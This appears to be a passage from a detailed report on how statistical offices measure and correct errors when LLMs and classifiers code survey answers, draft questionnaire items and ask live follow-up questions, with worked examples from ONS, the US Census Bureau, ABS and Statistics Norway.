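The variance of the corrected share is roughly the variance of the differences divided by *n*. It therefore depends on how much the model's errors vary and how many records people code, but hardly at all on what fraction of the records they code. In the example, the 95 percent margin of error is 0.7 percentage points. If the office ignored the model and used only the 2,000 human codes, the margin would be almost 1 point. Both figures leave out the survey's own sampling error. To reduce the margin to 0.5 points, people would have to code about 4,050 records with the model or 7,300 without it. *Power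 Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives general formulas for such sample sizes.

For rare categories, the correction can be worse than using the human codes alone. With *s* = 0.85 and *f* = 0.02, this happens when the true share is below about 2.3 percent, because the model's errors then outnumber the workers in the industry. A tuned version avoids most of the problem by giving a poor model less weight. But the office has to estimate that weight from the same sample, and in small samples the tuned version can also do worse than the human codes alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the tuned version helps only if the correlation between the model's values and the true ones is at least 1/√(*n* − 2). That is about 0.1 for 100 records and 0.35 for ten, so the limit matters mainly for small groups.

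### Why the sample has to be blind

These calculations assume that the people coding the sample do not see the model's codes. If they do see them and miss half of the model's errors in each direction, they find only half of the difference, so the correction is −0.575 points and the corrected share is about 5.6 percent instead of 5. In general, if they miss a share *m* of the errors in each direction, the correction is multiplied by 1 − *m*.

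The margin of error also shrinks, to 0.5 points, because the sample contains fewer differences. The typical 95 percent interval then runs from about 5.1 to 6.1 percent and just misses the true value. Missed errors therefore make the result wrong and also make it look more precise.

If reviewers miss one kind of error more often than the other, the correction can also be too large. For example, reviewers who found everyone the model wrongly included but nobody it wrongly left out would arrive at 4.25 percent.

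Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 crowdworkers to measure how much a model's suggestions change the labels people choose (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*). In the main part, people labelled the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 vaccination in New York. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and others saw none. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

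The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the human labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a label or adds a wrong one. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. People without suggestions found 4 excerpts in which someone based their vaccine decision on data, while people with suggestions found 19.

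The task was subjective, and the crowdworkers often disagreed even without suggestions, so trained coders would probably be harder to sway when coding occupations. But the NCHS verifiers showed that training alone is not enough to prevent it. The suggestions did not save time. People took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate them.

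Blind coders can see the model's answer after recording their own. Annotators worked in this order in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying the speakers of short texts. An expert later reviewed cases where the annotators and the model disagreed, and in several the model had found something people had overlooked. A statistical office that uses this order should keep the coders' first codes and not treat every disagreement as a model error.

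### When the human codes are wrong too

Blind coders also make mistakes, but the correction treats their codes as true. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) used simulations to study the effect of these mistakes. An automatic classifier labelled 50,000 records, two people labelled a random tenth of them, and an expert decided the label for some of that tenth.

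For a simple share, correcting the classifier with the two coders' majority label left an average error of less than one percentage point, but the intervals that should have contained the true share 95 percent of the time did so only 43 to 82 percent of the time. The results were much worse for a regression coefficient, which measures how strongly a characteristic such as age is related to the category. In every scenario, the estimate based on the majority label was at least 40 percent too small, and the intervals never contained the true value. As at NCHS, the majority label was weak because both coders often made the same mistake on a difficult record.

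Chew and Williams solve this with a second correction. They use an expert's decisions to correct the human labels, then use those labels to correct the classifier's. The expert reviews more of the records on which the coders disagree, but also a random selection of those on which they agree, because otherwise nobody would find the errors the coders share. Each decision is weighted by the inverse of the record's chance of selection, so a decision on a record with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. The office must therefore set these probabilities in advance and record them. With this correction, the intervals for the share contained the true value about 95 percent of the time.

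Based on simulations with 50,000 records, the suggested approach is for people to label 10 to 20 percent of records and for an expert to settle 10 to 25 percent of those. A much smaller share could be enough for a census, because precision depends mainly on the number of records people code. The method can't correct the expert's mistakes, so if an office's specialists all misread the same rule, their error stays in the published figure.

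### Regions and rare categories

A correction that is right for the whole country can be wrong for every region. Suppose two regions are the same size, and a model overstates an industry's share by 2 percentage points in the north but gets it right in the south. A national sample gives a correction of −1 point. Applying it everywhere makes the national figure right but leaves the north 1 point too high and the south 1 point too low. Mozer shows that a larger sample does not reduce this kind of error in a comparison between groups. The office has to correct each region separately, so it needs enough human-coded records in each.

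*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) covers how to divide up a limited number of human labels. The uncertainty there likewise depends on the model's remaining errors. An office should therefore have people code more records where those errors vary most, which may not be in the most populous areas.

Rare categories need something other than a simple random sample. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which audits labels that an AI gave to job advertisements, notes that such a sample contains almost no cases that the model missed. If an industry employs 0.5 percent of workers and the model misses 15 percent of them, a sample of 2,000 workers contains only one or two missed cases. The audit therefore draws separate samples from the records the model put in the category and from those it left out. An office that does this has to weight the results to reflect the different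 chances of selection. It could also draw more of the left-out records whose descriptions resemble the category. The paper recommends hiding both the model's label and the outcome that the analysis is meant to explain from the people who check the records, because people who know the outcome code differently.

### When an old test no longer holds

It would be expensive to have people code a new sample every month, so an office may want to reuse an old one. Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, compared two ways of doing this. One takes *s* and *f* from the old sample and solves the earlier formula for the true share:

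corrected share = (reported share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The other method, called the calibration estimator, uses the chance that a given code is right. When the true share is 10 percent, 82.5 percent of the people the model places in the industry belong there, and 1.7 percent of those it places elsewhere also belong in the industry. The office applies these two percentages to each month's new codes.

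The calibration estimator is the more accurate of the two when the random sample is fresh, but with an old sample it can be less accurate than no correction. When the true share falls to 5 percent, only 69 percent of the people whom the model places in the industry belong there, but the office still assumes 82.5 percent from the old sample. Its corrected estimate is 6.6 percent, further from the truth than the uncorrected 6.15 percent. The formula with *s* and *f* gives exactly 5 percent.

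Dividing by *s* − *f* also magnifies random errors, so that formula works badly with a poor classifier. It also requires *s* and *f* to stay the same, which Meertens and colleagues consider reasonable for a few months if people in a given industry keep describing their work in the same way. They conclude that offices have to keep paying for careful human coding over many years, and should count this cost when deciding whether machine learning saves money.

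*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) defines concept drift as a change over time in the relationship between a model's inputs and the right answers. Software can compare new inputs with older data and raise an alarm when they differ, for example because respondents have started to use new job titles. *Update Opacity* (2026), which describes this kind of monitoring, argues that making the effects of a model update visible is not enough. If a supplier replaces the model, the job descriptions stay the same, so the replacement does not trigger an alarm based on them.

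The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) codes most descriptions of workplace injuries automatically. Its model had been trained on cases coded before the pandemic, so in 2020 staff hand-coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona". BLS later added such cases to the training data and returned to automatic coding. This worked because everyone knew about the pandemic and a keyword could identify the cases. An office needs a regular random sample to notice less obvious changes. In slides from 2019, BLS recommended holding back some cases for continual reassessment.

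A new version of a model also needs to be tested on a gold-standard set before it goes into production. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes how BLS built one from 1,000 random injury cases with the original codes hidden. Three experts in different regions coded each case independently, and their codes were then reviewed. On average, two experts agreed on only 70.4 percent of the codes. Some descriptions have no obvious code. For example, "firefighter/paramedic" fits two occupations. A small difference between two models' scores on such a set may therefore reflect how the reviewers settled the ambiguous cases.

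Overall accuracy is not enough for this test. Suppose the current model has *s* = 0.85 and *f* = 0.02, and a new version has *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.025. If the true share is 5 percent, both models code about 97.4 percent of workers correctly. But when the office switches, the reported share rises from 6.15 to 7.1 percent, so the published series shows growth even though the true share has not changed.

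Models can also err in opposite directions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three LLMs on six tasks and found that some avoided harmful labels while others used them too often. It recommends measuring the error rate for each category on a gold-standard sample, as well as the effect on the final result. For a monthly series, an office can also run the old and new versions side by side for a few months to see how large the break is, but only human codes can show which version is closer to the truth.

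A random set of 1,000 records contains only about 50 people from an industry with a 5 percent share. An estimate of *s* = 0.85 from 50 people has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the set could easily miss a drop to 0.80. The office can add more records from small categories, but it then has to weight the records before estimating totals. The set also goes out of date. BLS moved to a new classification of injuries for 2023 and had to convert its training data. Lyberg notes that a set of known codes drawn from an earlier survey is practical for testing coders but can't be used to control current production. The same limits apply when an office uses such a set to test a model. The set can show that version B is better than version A on old records, but not how many of this month's codes are wrong.

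### Sending people to the records that matter most

Offices have long concentrated their reviewers' time on the records that could change the result most. This is called selective editing. Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning*, describe how Statistics Spain does it. For a code, the score is:

score = survey weight × probability that the code is wrong

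The survey weight is the number of people in the population whom a respondent represents. A code with a 5 percent chance of error and a weight of 2,000 scores 100 (0.05 × 2,000), while one with a 30 percent chance and a weight of 200 scores 60 (0.30 × 200), so the first goes to a reviewer sooner. For a number such as a company's turnover, the score also depends on the likely size of the error.

Statistics Spain tried this on social class, which it derives from occupation codes, in a health survey. A machine-learning model used past records before and after correction to estimate each record's chance of error. To test the ranking, staff reviewed the first 5,000 questionnaires in full. The top half contained about 75 percent of the records with errors, compared with the 50 percent expected in a random half. Reviewing only the top half would therefore have missed about a quarter of the records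 with errors.

Selective editing suits business surveys especially well because a few large companies can dominate a total. It works less well for an LLM's systematic errors. If a model miscodes 20,000 people with small weights in the same way, no record gets a high score, but together the errors can shift a total. The score also measures an error's size but not its direction, so errors that cancel out rank as high as errors that add up.

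The method also depends on records of past corrections. If clerks saw the model's codes while correcting them, the records contain missed errors that are marked as correct, and the method will tend to rank similar errors low.

Reviewers can learn little about the other records from the errors they find in high-scoring ones, because the office did not choose the high-scoring records at random. An office can therefore have people review every record above a certain score and blind-code a random sample of those below it. The review corrects the most influential records one by one, and the difference estimator uses the sample to correct the total for the others.

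## Survey questions written by AI

Correcting a total with a human-coded sample works only if the questionnaire asked about what the statistic is supposed to measure. If it asked about something slightly different, the published figure will be wrong even if clerks code every answer perfectly.

An LLM can draft questions before a survey starts, which staff then review and test. It can also write new questions during an interview in response to what the respondent has just typed, and the respondent is usually the first person to read them.

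### A clear question about the wrong thing

To count as unemployed in the Swedish labour force survey, most people must have looked for work in the last four weeks. Suppose the questionnaire includes the question "In the last four weeks, have you done anything to find work?" and an LLM is used to make it shorter and friendlier. The LLM returns "Are you currently looking for work?"

The new version is easy to read and doesn't push anyone towards an answer. But it drops the four-week period and asks how people see themselves rather than what they did. Someone who applied for three jobs three weeks ago and is waiting for replies may answer no, while someone who wants a job but has done nothing about it for two months may answer yes.

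If one in ten unemployed people answered no to the new version, and nobody's answer changed in the other direction, 51,000 people would no longer be counted as unemployed or in the labour force. Sweden's unemployment rate for 2025 would be 459,000 / 5,722,000, or 8.0 percent, instead of 8.8. The difference is twice the actual rise in the rate that year.

### What each check on a draft can find

In an expert review, a survey methodologist and a subject specialist read the draft. They can find leading wording, two questions in one and missing answer options. They will also find that the four-week period is missing if they compare the draft with the official definition word by word. A reviewer who checks only whether the question is clear will approve the draft, because it is clearer than the original. One way to avoid this mistake is to list what the question must contain, such as the period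 and the activity, before opening the draft.

Reviewers can tell little from a text's style. When the Australian Bureau of Statistics used ChatGPT to help update its occupation classification, two-thirds of its analysts could not tell the model's text from text written by people, according to Information Age's *ABS used ChatGPT to write ANZSCO job descriptions*. The output scored only about 69 percent on precision (how much of it was right) and recall (how much of the right content it included).

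Experts are also poor judges of how other people understand an ordinary word. In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks someone to answer a draft question and explain how they arrived at the answer. In the UK government's *Community Engagement Survey 2025-26 Cognitive Testing Findings* (2025), for example, participants generally thought an introduction about feeling "connected" to people was clear, but said the word's meaning would depend on the relationship.

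Researchers usually hold only a few such interviews, so they can miss a problem that affects a minority. If one in ten unemployed people would answer the new Swedish question differently, ten interviews with randomly chosen unemployed people have a 35 percent chance of including none of them. It is better to deliberately recruit people near the edge of the definition, such as those waiting to hear from an employer.

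Translations need a separate check, because two words with the same dictionary meaning can refer to different groups. In German statistics, *erwerbslos* describes people who are unemployed by the international definition, which depends on looking for work, while *arbeitslos* describes people registered as unemployed with the employment agency. Both words translate back into English as "unemployed", so translating the question back would not reveal the difference. Two translators who work separately and then discuss their versions with a labour market specialist are more likely to notice it. Two translations from the same LLM could easily contain the same mistake.

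A pilot runs the whole questionnaire on a small sample to show how long the interview takes, where people give up, which questions they skip and whether the software sends them to the right next question. DSIT's *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, a government survey of how businesses use data, used cognitive testing to check whether people understood the new questions, and a pilot to measure interview length. A pilot would probably show nothing wrong with "Are you currently looking for work?", since people can answer it quickly.

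To see the effect on the unemployment rate, the office has to compare the two versions directly. If it gives each version to a separate random group, it needs about 18,000 members of the labour force per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 8.8 to 8.0 percent. Sweden's entire monthly sample is 17,000 people. Asking the same people both questions requires far fewer people. Among 1,000 members of the labour force, about nine would change status, and an interviewer could ask them why. But the first answer may influence the second.

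Even a well-tested change can break a time series. The Irish Times' *Would you tell an AI interviewer what you really think?* (2026) describes the UK's Skills and Employment Survey, which has used face-to-face interviews to ask people about their work since the 1980s. In those interviews, 17 percent were dissatisfied with their jobs in 2012 and 14 percent in 2024, but in an online survey the researchers also ran in 2024, 23 percent were dissatisfied. If the online survey had replaced the interviews, dissatisfaction would have appeared to rise by six points since 2012 instead of falling by three. The researchers found that people were sometimes more positive when a person asked the questions. They could not have learned the size of this effect by reading the questionnaire, so an office changing the wording or the way of asking has to run the old and new versions side by side.

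### Comparing AI drafts with experts' questions

*Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025) reports a small comparison in which an LLM wrote survey questions and the researchers pretested them in a simulated pilot study, with an LLM in place of real respondents. Experts judged the questions before and after this pretest, and participants compared five of the pretested questions with those of a traditional questionnaire.

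They preferred the LLM's version of four of the five pretested questions because its longer wording explained the content better, though they also found it harder to read. Five questions are too few to show much. If a coin toss had decided each comparison, the LLM's version would still have been chosen for at least four of the five questions almost one time in five. A preference for a question also doesn't show that the question measures the right thing.

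More worryingly, the simulated pretest made the questions wordier and more complex, and one expert noticed questions that they would have answered "yes" before the revision and "no" after it. The pretest introduced this serious fault and a person found it, which supports Gligorić's concern about simulated respondents.

The UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) has also experimented with generating survey questions automatically, one of several exploratory case studies in its conference paper *AI and quality in official statistics* (2025). The paper describes the lack of agreed frameworks for evaluating LLM output in official statistics as a significant challenge and suggests that existing quality rules may need adapting.

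In the meantime, an office could measure its own reviewers' miss and overcorrection rates by testing them on draft questions with known faults, taken from its reports on past cognitive interviews. It could test an LLM reviewer the same way, preferably with unpublished reports, since the model's training data may include published ones.

### Questions written during the interview

Live follow-up questions are most useful where people's first answers are too vague. *The Impact of Question Framing on the Performance of Automatic Occupation Coding* (2025) explains that the wording of survey questions about work affects how long and specific the answers are, and therefore how accurately anyone can code them. An interviewer who hears "I work in a school" can ask what kind of school, which a fixed online form can't do.

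This became a practical problem for ONS when it began to replace its main labour market survey, the Labour Force Survey. Low response rates had led it to suspend the survey's estimates in 2023, according to OSR's *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026). The replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, is mainly online, and ONS found it "problematic" to collect industry and occupation without an interviewer. In 2026 *Progress against 2025 recommendations*, by the regulator OSR, still listed the accuracy of these answers among the problems to solve.

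Survey Assist is an Office for National Statistics (ONS) tool that matches survey answers about people's work to industry codes. According to an ONS transparency record from October 2025, it starts with the standard questions on a person's job and employer. Some answers, such as "primary school", match a code directly, but "school" does not. If there is no direct match, a search tool called ClassifAI converts the answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the industry descriptions with the most similar numbers as candidates.

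The LLM then compares the candidates with the answer and, if it judges that the answer is not enough to choose between them, writes a follow-up. The 2025 prototype asked one open question and one closed question. The tool uses all the answers to assign the final code, which the respondent neither sees nor confirms. During testing it also displays the code it would have assigned without the follow-up. In October 2025 the tool could assign only industry codes, with occupation codes planned for later.

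The search can leave the right code off the list of candidates, or the LLM can treat a vague answer as clear and ask no follow-up question. Someone who later reads the original answer might notice either mistake. A bad follow-up question is harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 people type "school". Of these, 450 work in primary schools, 350 in secondary schools, and 200 in nurseries, language schools or driving schools. If the closed follow-up question offers only "primary" and "secondary", and those 200 people pick whichever seems closer, all 1,000 get a detailed industry code, but 200 of the codes are wrong.

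A clerk who reads "school", the follow-up question and the answer "secondary" would choose the same code as the model. Even blind coding can't detect this error, because the follow-up question has changed the evidence the clerk sees. The open question would give some of the 200 a chance to explain, though they may not take it. To measure how often this happens, the office needs information from outside the interview, such as a call from a trained interviewer or the employer's industry in a business register.

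### The test on 1,000 people

ONS has tried the follow-up questions on about 1,000 people. Rzeczpospolita's *AI zamiast ręcznej pracy. Brytyjski urząd liczy oszczędności w tysiącach godzin*, a Polish newspaper article based on Financial Times reporting, says that the additional question made it possible to classify the work of 43 percent of respondents more precisely. The share of people who completed the survey did not fall.

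With 1,000 people, the margin of error on the 43 percent is about 3 points, so the follow-up clearly changes many codes. But a more detailed code can still be wrong. In the school example, judging codes by their detail would count the 200 people with wrong codes as successes. The result on completion is reassuring, though a test of this size could easily miss a fall of one or two points. ONS had also planned to use volunteers for its online test, and volunteers may be more patient than people in a random sample.

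Research on similar tools has the same limitation. NORC's *Generative AI Can Enhance Survey Interviews* describes an experiment in which follow-up questions from an LLM made open answers more specific and detailed, as judged by three trained coders. *SOCbot* (2026) presents a tool that codes occupation during the interview and asks for details when the job title is not enough. Its coding was about as reliable as that of trained human coders. However, coder reliability measures agreement, and coders can agree on the wrong code if a leading question has distorted the answer.

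The benefit may also differ between groups. The Irish Times reports on experiments by Nesta, a UK innovation agency, with AI interviewers that hold much longer conversations. In the early experiments, people gave short, thin answers, and some looked up the "right" answer with ChatGPT. Now that people can answer by voice, those who are sceptical of AI still tend to be brief, but people who can use their first language say far more than they did in face-to-face interviews in English. If the same happens with Survey Assist, industry codes will improve more for some groups than for others. ONS says it is checking whether the tool works less well for certain industries or for jobs often done by people with protected characteristics, such as a particular ethnicity or sex.

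In the October 2025 record, Survey Assist was still in pre-deployment and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a possible move to Gemini 2.0. Google has since replaced both with newer models, so ONS will need to test whichever version it finally uses. *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* (McKeown and Lambert, 2026) reports that a first assessment in July 2026 confirmed that the survey itself isn't ready either, and that industry and occupation data are among the issues still to address. If the evidence supports it, ONS will switch its headline labour market figures to the new survey in November 2027.

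### Whether ONS can do without reviewing single outputs

Clerks check the codes during testing, and people also judge the quality of the questions. Once the tool is part of the survey, ONS plans to use its questions and codes without reviewing them individually. Its main reasons are that there will be too many outputs to review, a code has no direct effect on the person it describes, and the online survey already codes its answers automatically.

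ONS's upper limit on the number of interviews works out at 1.08 million household questionnaires a year, many covering several people. Reading one follow-up from each, at a minute apiece, would take 18,000 hours. The real number will be much lower, because many households don't respond and many answers need no follow-up, but reading everything would still be impractical.

Reading a random sample of 2,000 exchanges a quarter, at two minutes each, would take about 67 hours and give reviewers an 86 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that occurs once in every 1,000 exchanges. ONS says its survey team reviews the outputs to make sure the algorithms have produced them correctly, but it doesn't describe a regular random sample of live questions and answers. Such a sample would at least show whether closed questions leave out obvious options.

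Nobody loses a benefit or a job because of a wrong industry code in a survey, though a repeated error can shift the totals, which are what the survey is for. An offensive or upsetting question, however, affects the respondent immediately.

The comparison with existing practice is more convincing. The online survey used to accept whatever people typed and assign the best-fitting code, so ONS is not removing a human check, although the older Labour Force Survey has some clerical coding. If Survey Assist makes fewer errors than the old method, the statistics will improve even without review. But the old method left many vague answers uncoded, and analysts could see how many there were. With a follow-up question, such an answer can instead receive a wrong code that looks like any other. ONS expects a net improvement, but to confirm it, ONS needs to compare the codes with people's true industries.

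Instead of individual review, ONS plans to run a gold-standard set through the tool at regular intervals and whenever Google updates the model. This can reveal changes in how the tool codes a given answer. The automatic tests should also cover whether the follow-up questions are relevant and follow good practice. But the set consists of past answers to the standard questions, so it contains no real replies to a question the LLM has just written. ONS tests the follow-ups with personas, which are simulated respondents based on the coded answers. A persona built from the answer "school" has no actual workplace, so testing with it can't reveal that the right option was missing.

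Survey Assist uses the 2007 classification, but ONS (2026) has finalised a successor, so the tool's industry descriptions and the codes in the gold-standard set will also need updating.

Profanity filters block offensive words but not polite questions that lead people to the wrong answer. ONS also intends to label the AI's questions and let people skip them. OpenResearch's *Can AI help surveys keep up with how people work today?* describes another live survey with similar controls, which limits the number of follow-ups in parts of the interview and lets people type a command to skip a question or leave the chat. Skipping helps when a question is obviously irrelevant, and a high skip rate would be a useful warning. But someone who works at a language school may not realise that "primary or secondary?" is a faulty question, and skipping it leaves the original answer as vague as before.

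As a last safeguard before publication, analysts check whether the figures are plausible and look into industries that seem over- or under-represented. This check will be hardest in the first months. If the follow-ups make a large share of codes more precise, analysts will expect the industry figures to change, but they won't be able to tell from the totals alone which changes are improvements. ONS could reduce this problem by also coding the original answers with its old system for a while and publishing both series. The code that Survey Assist assigns before the follow-up can't replace the old system's code in this comparison, because it comes from the new tool.

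ONS could also avoid some of the risk by using questions that people have tested in advance. It rejected look-up lists, in which respondents choose their own code, in its record because the classifications are so complex. Newer evidence suggests that these lists are worth reconsidering, at least for occupation. *Evaluating a respondent-led look-up tool for occupation coding* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,195 adults in England in which such a tool had a coding success rate of 86.8 percent.

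As a compromise, the LLM could draft follow-ups for the most common vague answers before the survey starts. The ClassifAI tool can already suggest a follow-up question and explain why an answer is hard to code. ONS Data Science Campus' *ClassifAI* suggests that questionnaire designers could use this to find persistent problems with their wording. Staff could test the most frequent follow-ups with expert review and cognitive interviews, so the tool would only have to choose the right one during the survey. Everyone who typed "school" would get the same tested question, with an option for driving schools. The LLM would write new questions only for rare answers, leaving far fewer live questions for people to sample.

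## Industry and occupation codes assigned by AI

A statistical office has to turn people's answers about their work into codes whether or not it asks a follow-up question, and some answers fit several codes. RIMPA (2026), an association for records managers, points out that two Australians in different occupations may both have the job title "Administration Officer". If neither adds detail on the census form, both may receive a code that is too broad. The form also asks about the person's main tasks, and the answers can distinguish the two occupations.

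"Administrator" on its own is even vaguer. It could mean a clerk who processes forms, an office manager, a personal assistant or someone who looks after a database. These jobs belong to different major groups of the classification, so the choice affects even the broadest published tables. If the person adds "I process invoices for a hospital", a coding clerk can choose a clerical occupation and code the industry as hospitals. Without that detail, the best anyone can do is pick the most likely code.

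### Which answers go to clerks

Most automatic coding systems score each possible code for a job description and accept the best one if its score is above a threshold. Clerks code the remaining descriptions. The US Census Bureau uses this method for the American Community Survey, a household survey that collects more than 2 million job descriptions a year.

*From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the bureau's old and new systems. The old one, introduced in 2012, looked up words and phrases in a dictionary built from clerks' past codes. When several codes matched, a statistical model estimated the probability that each was right. If either the industry code or the occupation code scored below 88 percent, clerks coded both, although the slides mention a threshold of 90 percent in one place.

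The new system went live in late 2025 and is based on Llama, an open LLM from Meta. It assigns a probability to every code on the bureau's lists instead of writing out a code as text, so it can't invent a code, though it can still choose the wrong one. It predicts industry and occupation together, which lets it use "hospital" as a clue to the occupation and "registered nurse" as a clue to the industry. The bureau trained it on answers that clerks had coded in 2024, then trained it further on problematic cases.

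The new threshold is 0.82, which gives an error rate of about 6 percent, the highest the bureau allows its clerks. This is not necessarily laxer than the old threshold of 88 percent, because two models can give the same score to codes of very different reliability.

Of every 100 cases, the new system is confident about both codes in 52, about only the industry in 18, about only the occupation in 16, and about neither in 14. Clerks therefore receive 48 cases, compared with 72 under the old system. In 34 of those 48, the model is confident about one code. If clerks code these 34 cases without seeing the model's answers, the bureau can compare the model's confident codes with the clerks' without any extra coding work. But these jobs were hard to code in at least one respect, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the 52 cases that clerks never see.

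The 6 percent error rate is an average. If the bureau's scores are well calibrated, so that, for example, codes that score 0.82 are right 82 percent of the time, the codes that only just pass are wrong 18 percent of the time, three times the limit for clerks. Clerks would probably also make more mistakes than usual on these descriptions, so they might not do better. The bureau could find out by having them code a sample of cases just above the threshold.

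Automatic coding also removes the easy cases from the clerks' work. Beckhusen and colleagues advise watching the referral rate, since more referrals could undo the savings. If the bureau trains the next model only on answers that clerks have coded, the training data will contain few easy cases, such as ordinary nurses and teachers. Adding the current model's codes would carry that model's mistakes into the training data.

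### What a confidence score means

Scores between 0 and 1 are not always probabilities. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) runs an occupation coding service for government agencies and other organisations. For a software developer who writes code and tests, its *WoAG Occupation Coding Service User Guide* (2025) gives example scores of 0.61 for software engineer, 0.44 for developer programmer and 0.44 for a residual group of programmers. Only one code can be right, but the scores add up to 1.49, so 0.61 can't mean a 61 percent chance. Such scores are still useful for ranking codes, and an office can set a threshold by checking how often codes with a given score match the codes clerks assign.

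The simplest way to get a confidence score from an LLM that generates text is to ask for one, but the reply is also generated text. The model may write "95 percent" because those words are likely to follow a correct-looking code, even if such codes are right only 80 percent of the time. Statistics Norway got poor results when it asked several small LLMs how confident they were.

An office with access to the model's internal probabilities can use those instead. If the model writes a code as two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability of the whole code is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This is the probability that the model writes that code in response to that prompt, which may differ from the probability that the code is right.

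The difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy matters most when a search tool first narrows the classification to a shortlist. If the right code isn't on the list, the model may still be almost certain about a wrong one. In an experiment by the European project AIML4OS, the ten highest-ranked codes included the right one for 96 percent of occupations but only 78 percent of industries.

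### Keeping several codes

Conformal prediction uses scores without assuming that they are accurate probabilities. It produces a set of codes that contains the right one at a rate the office chooses in advance. This requires past records that clerks have coded and that the model did not see in training. For example, an office might have 999 such records and want the set to contain the clerk's code 90 percent of the time.

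1. For each past record, the office subtracts the probability the model gave to the clerk's code from 1. If the model gave that code 0.8, the result is 0.2. A high result means that the model considered the clerk's code unlikely.
2. It sorts the 999 results from low to high and takes the one in position (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900. Suppose this is 0.93.
3. For each new record, it keeps every code to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.93 = 0.07.

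The method works because a new record from the same population is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 possible positions in the sorted list. In 900 of those positions, its result is no higher than the cut-off, so the set includes the code a clerk would have chosen. This holds even for a bad model, but the sets will be larger.

For "administrator", the model might assign 0.45 to general clerk, 0.25 to office manager, 0.12 to personal assistant and 0.08 to database administrator, with the remaining 0.10 spread thinly over other codes. The set then contains all four occupations, so the office knows the answer is ambiguous and can send it to a coding clerk or ask a follow-up question. For "registered nurse", the model might assign 0.97 to a single code, which the office could accept automatically.

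But the 90 percent holds across all records, and may not hold for the ones the office accepts automatically. Suppose 600 of 1,000 new records get a single code, which the office accepts, and 400 get several. About 100 of the 1,000 sets will miss the clerk's code. If all 100 are single codes, only 83 percent of the accepted codes match the clerk's. The sets could also include the clerk's code 95 percent of the time for nurses and 40 percent for army chefs. An office can calculate a separate cut-off for each group, but it needs enough past records in each one.

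The guarantee also depends on how clerks coded the old records. If they usually coded "administrator" as a general clerk without reading the task description, the sets will reproduce that habit 90 percent of the time. If people start to describe their jobs differently, or the office changes the question, the old records no longer represent the new ones.

### Confident errors

Sending only low-confidence codes to clerks leaves the model's confident errors unchecked. The Australian coder treats whatever people type as a description of a job. According to the ABS user guide, it codes "prisoner" as Correctional Officer and "student" as Student Services Adviser. A clerk would notice either mistake immediately if the record were sent for review.

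A higher threshold may not catch an error. If a model gives the prisoner's code a score of 0.99, raising the threshold from 0.82 to 0.95 sends many more descriptions to clerks, but the prisoner's is still accepted automatically. The office has to find such errors another way, such as by blind-coding a random sample of the accepted records. If 6 percent of the roughly one million cases that the US Census Bureau accepts automatically each year contain an error, about 60,000 cases are affected. A sample of 2,000 accepted cases would contain about 120 of them, enough to reveal common patterns.

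Confident errors can also shift the published distribution. *Ain't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested three LLMs on sorting about 5,000 German answers on why people take part in surveys into 22 categories. The models were better at some categories than others, so without extra training on coded answers, their distribution of reasons differed from the human experts'. Newer models would probably do better than those tested, which included GPT-4o.

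Systematic coding errors also happened before LLMs. The UK Office for National Statistics published *The impact of miscoding of occupational data* (2022) after it found an occupation coding error across its social surveys. Statistical offices often use the same coding system for many surveys, so one mistake can affect all of them, and comparing the surveys may not reveal it.

### Results at ONS

ONS tested an early version of ClassifAI, the search tool used in Survey Assist, on thousands of labour market survey answers that clerks had coded between October 2023 and March 2024. Google's Gemini Pro chose an industry code from the tool's shortlist or marked the answer as uncodable. The LLM agreed with the clerks only marginally more often than a logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, both on broad industry groups and on the most detailed codes.

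That comparison covered only answers that clerks could code, so it couldn't measure how often the LLM assigned a code to an answer that was too vague. Recognising such answers is one of the tool's main advantages. An office could test this by including answers that clerks couldn't code and counting how many the model also leaves uncoded.

ONS has since put an LLM-based coder into production for occupations and industries. According to Rzeczpospolita, Andrew Banks of ONS said it raised the accuracy of industry codes from 71 to 80 percent and saved 350 hours a year on two surveys. That cut the share of wrong codes by almost a third. The time saved is about ten weeks of one person's work, so the main benefit so far is accuracy. The article doesn't explain how ONS decided which codes were right, so the 80 percent is hard to compare with other offices' results.

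### Receipts in Norway and the UK

Household budget surveys pose a similar problem, because staff have to match purchases such as "apple juice 1L" on a receipt to one of about 300 categories in COICOP, an international classification of household spending. In its 2022 survey, Statistics Norway used a conventional machine-learning model that got 63 percent of the codes right. The office found a threshold above which 90 percent of the codes were right. It automatically accepted the codes for about 23,000 of 60,000 different items, and staff handled the rest.

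A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much work it can save. When Statistics Norway added the shop's name to the model's input, overall accuracy hardly changed, but the share of items the agency could accept at the 90 percent standard rose from 15 to 37 percent. The shop's name apparently made it easier to separate the model's correct predictions from its errors.

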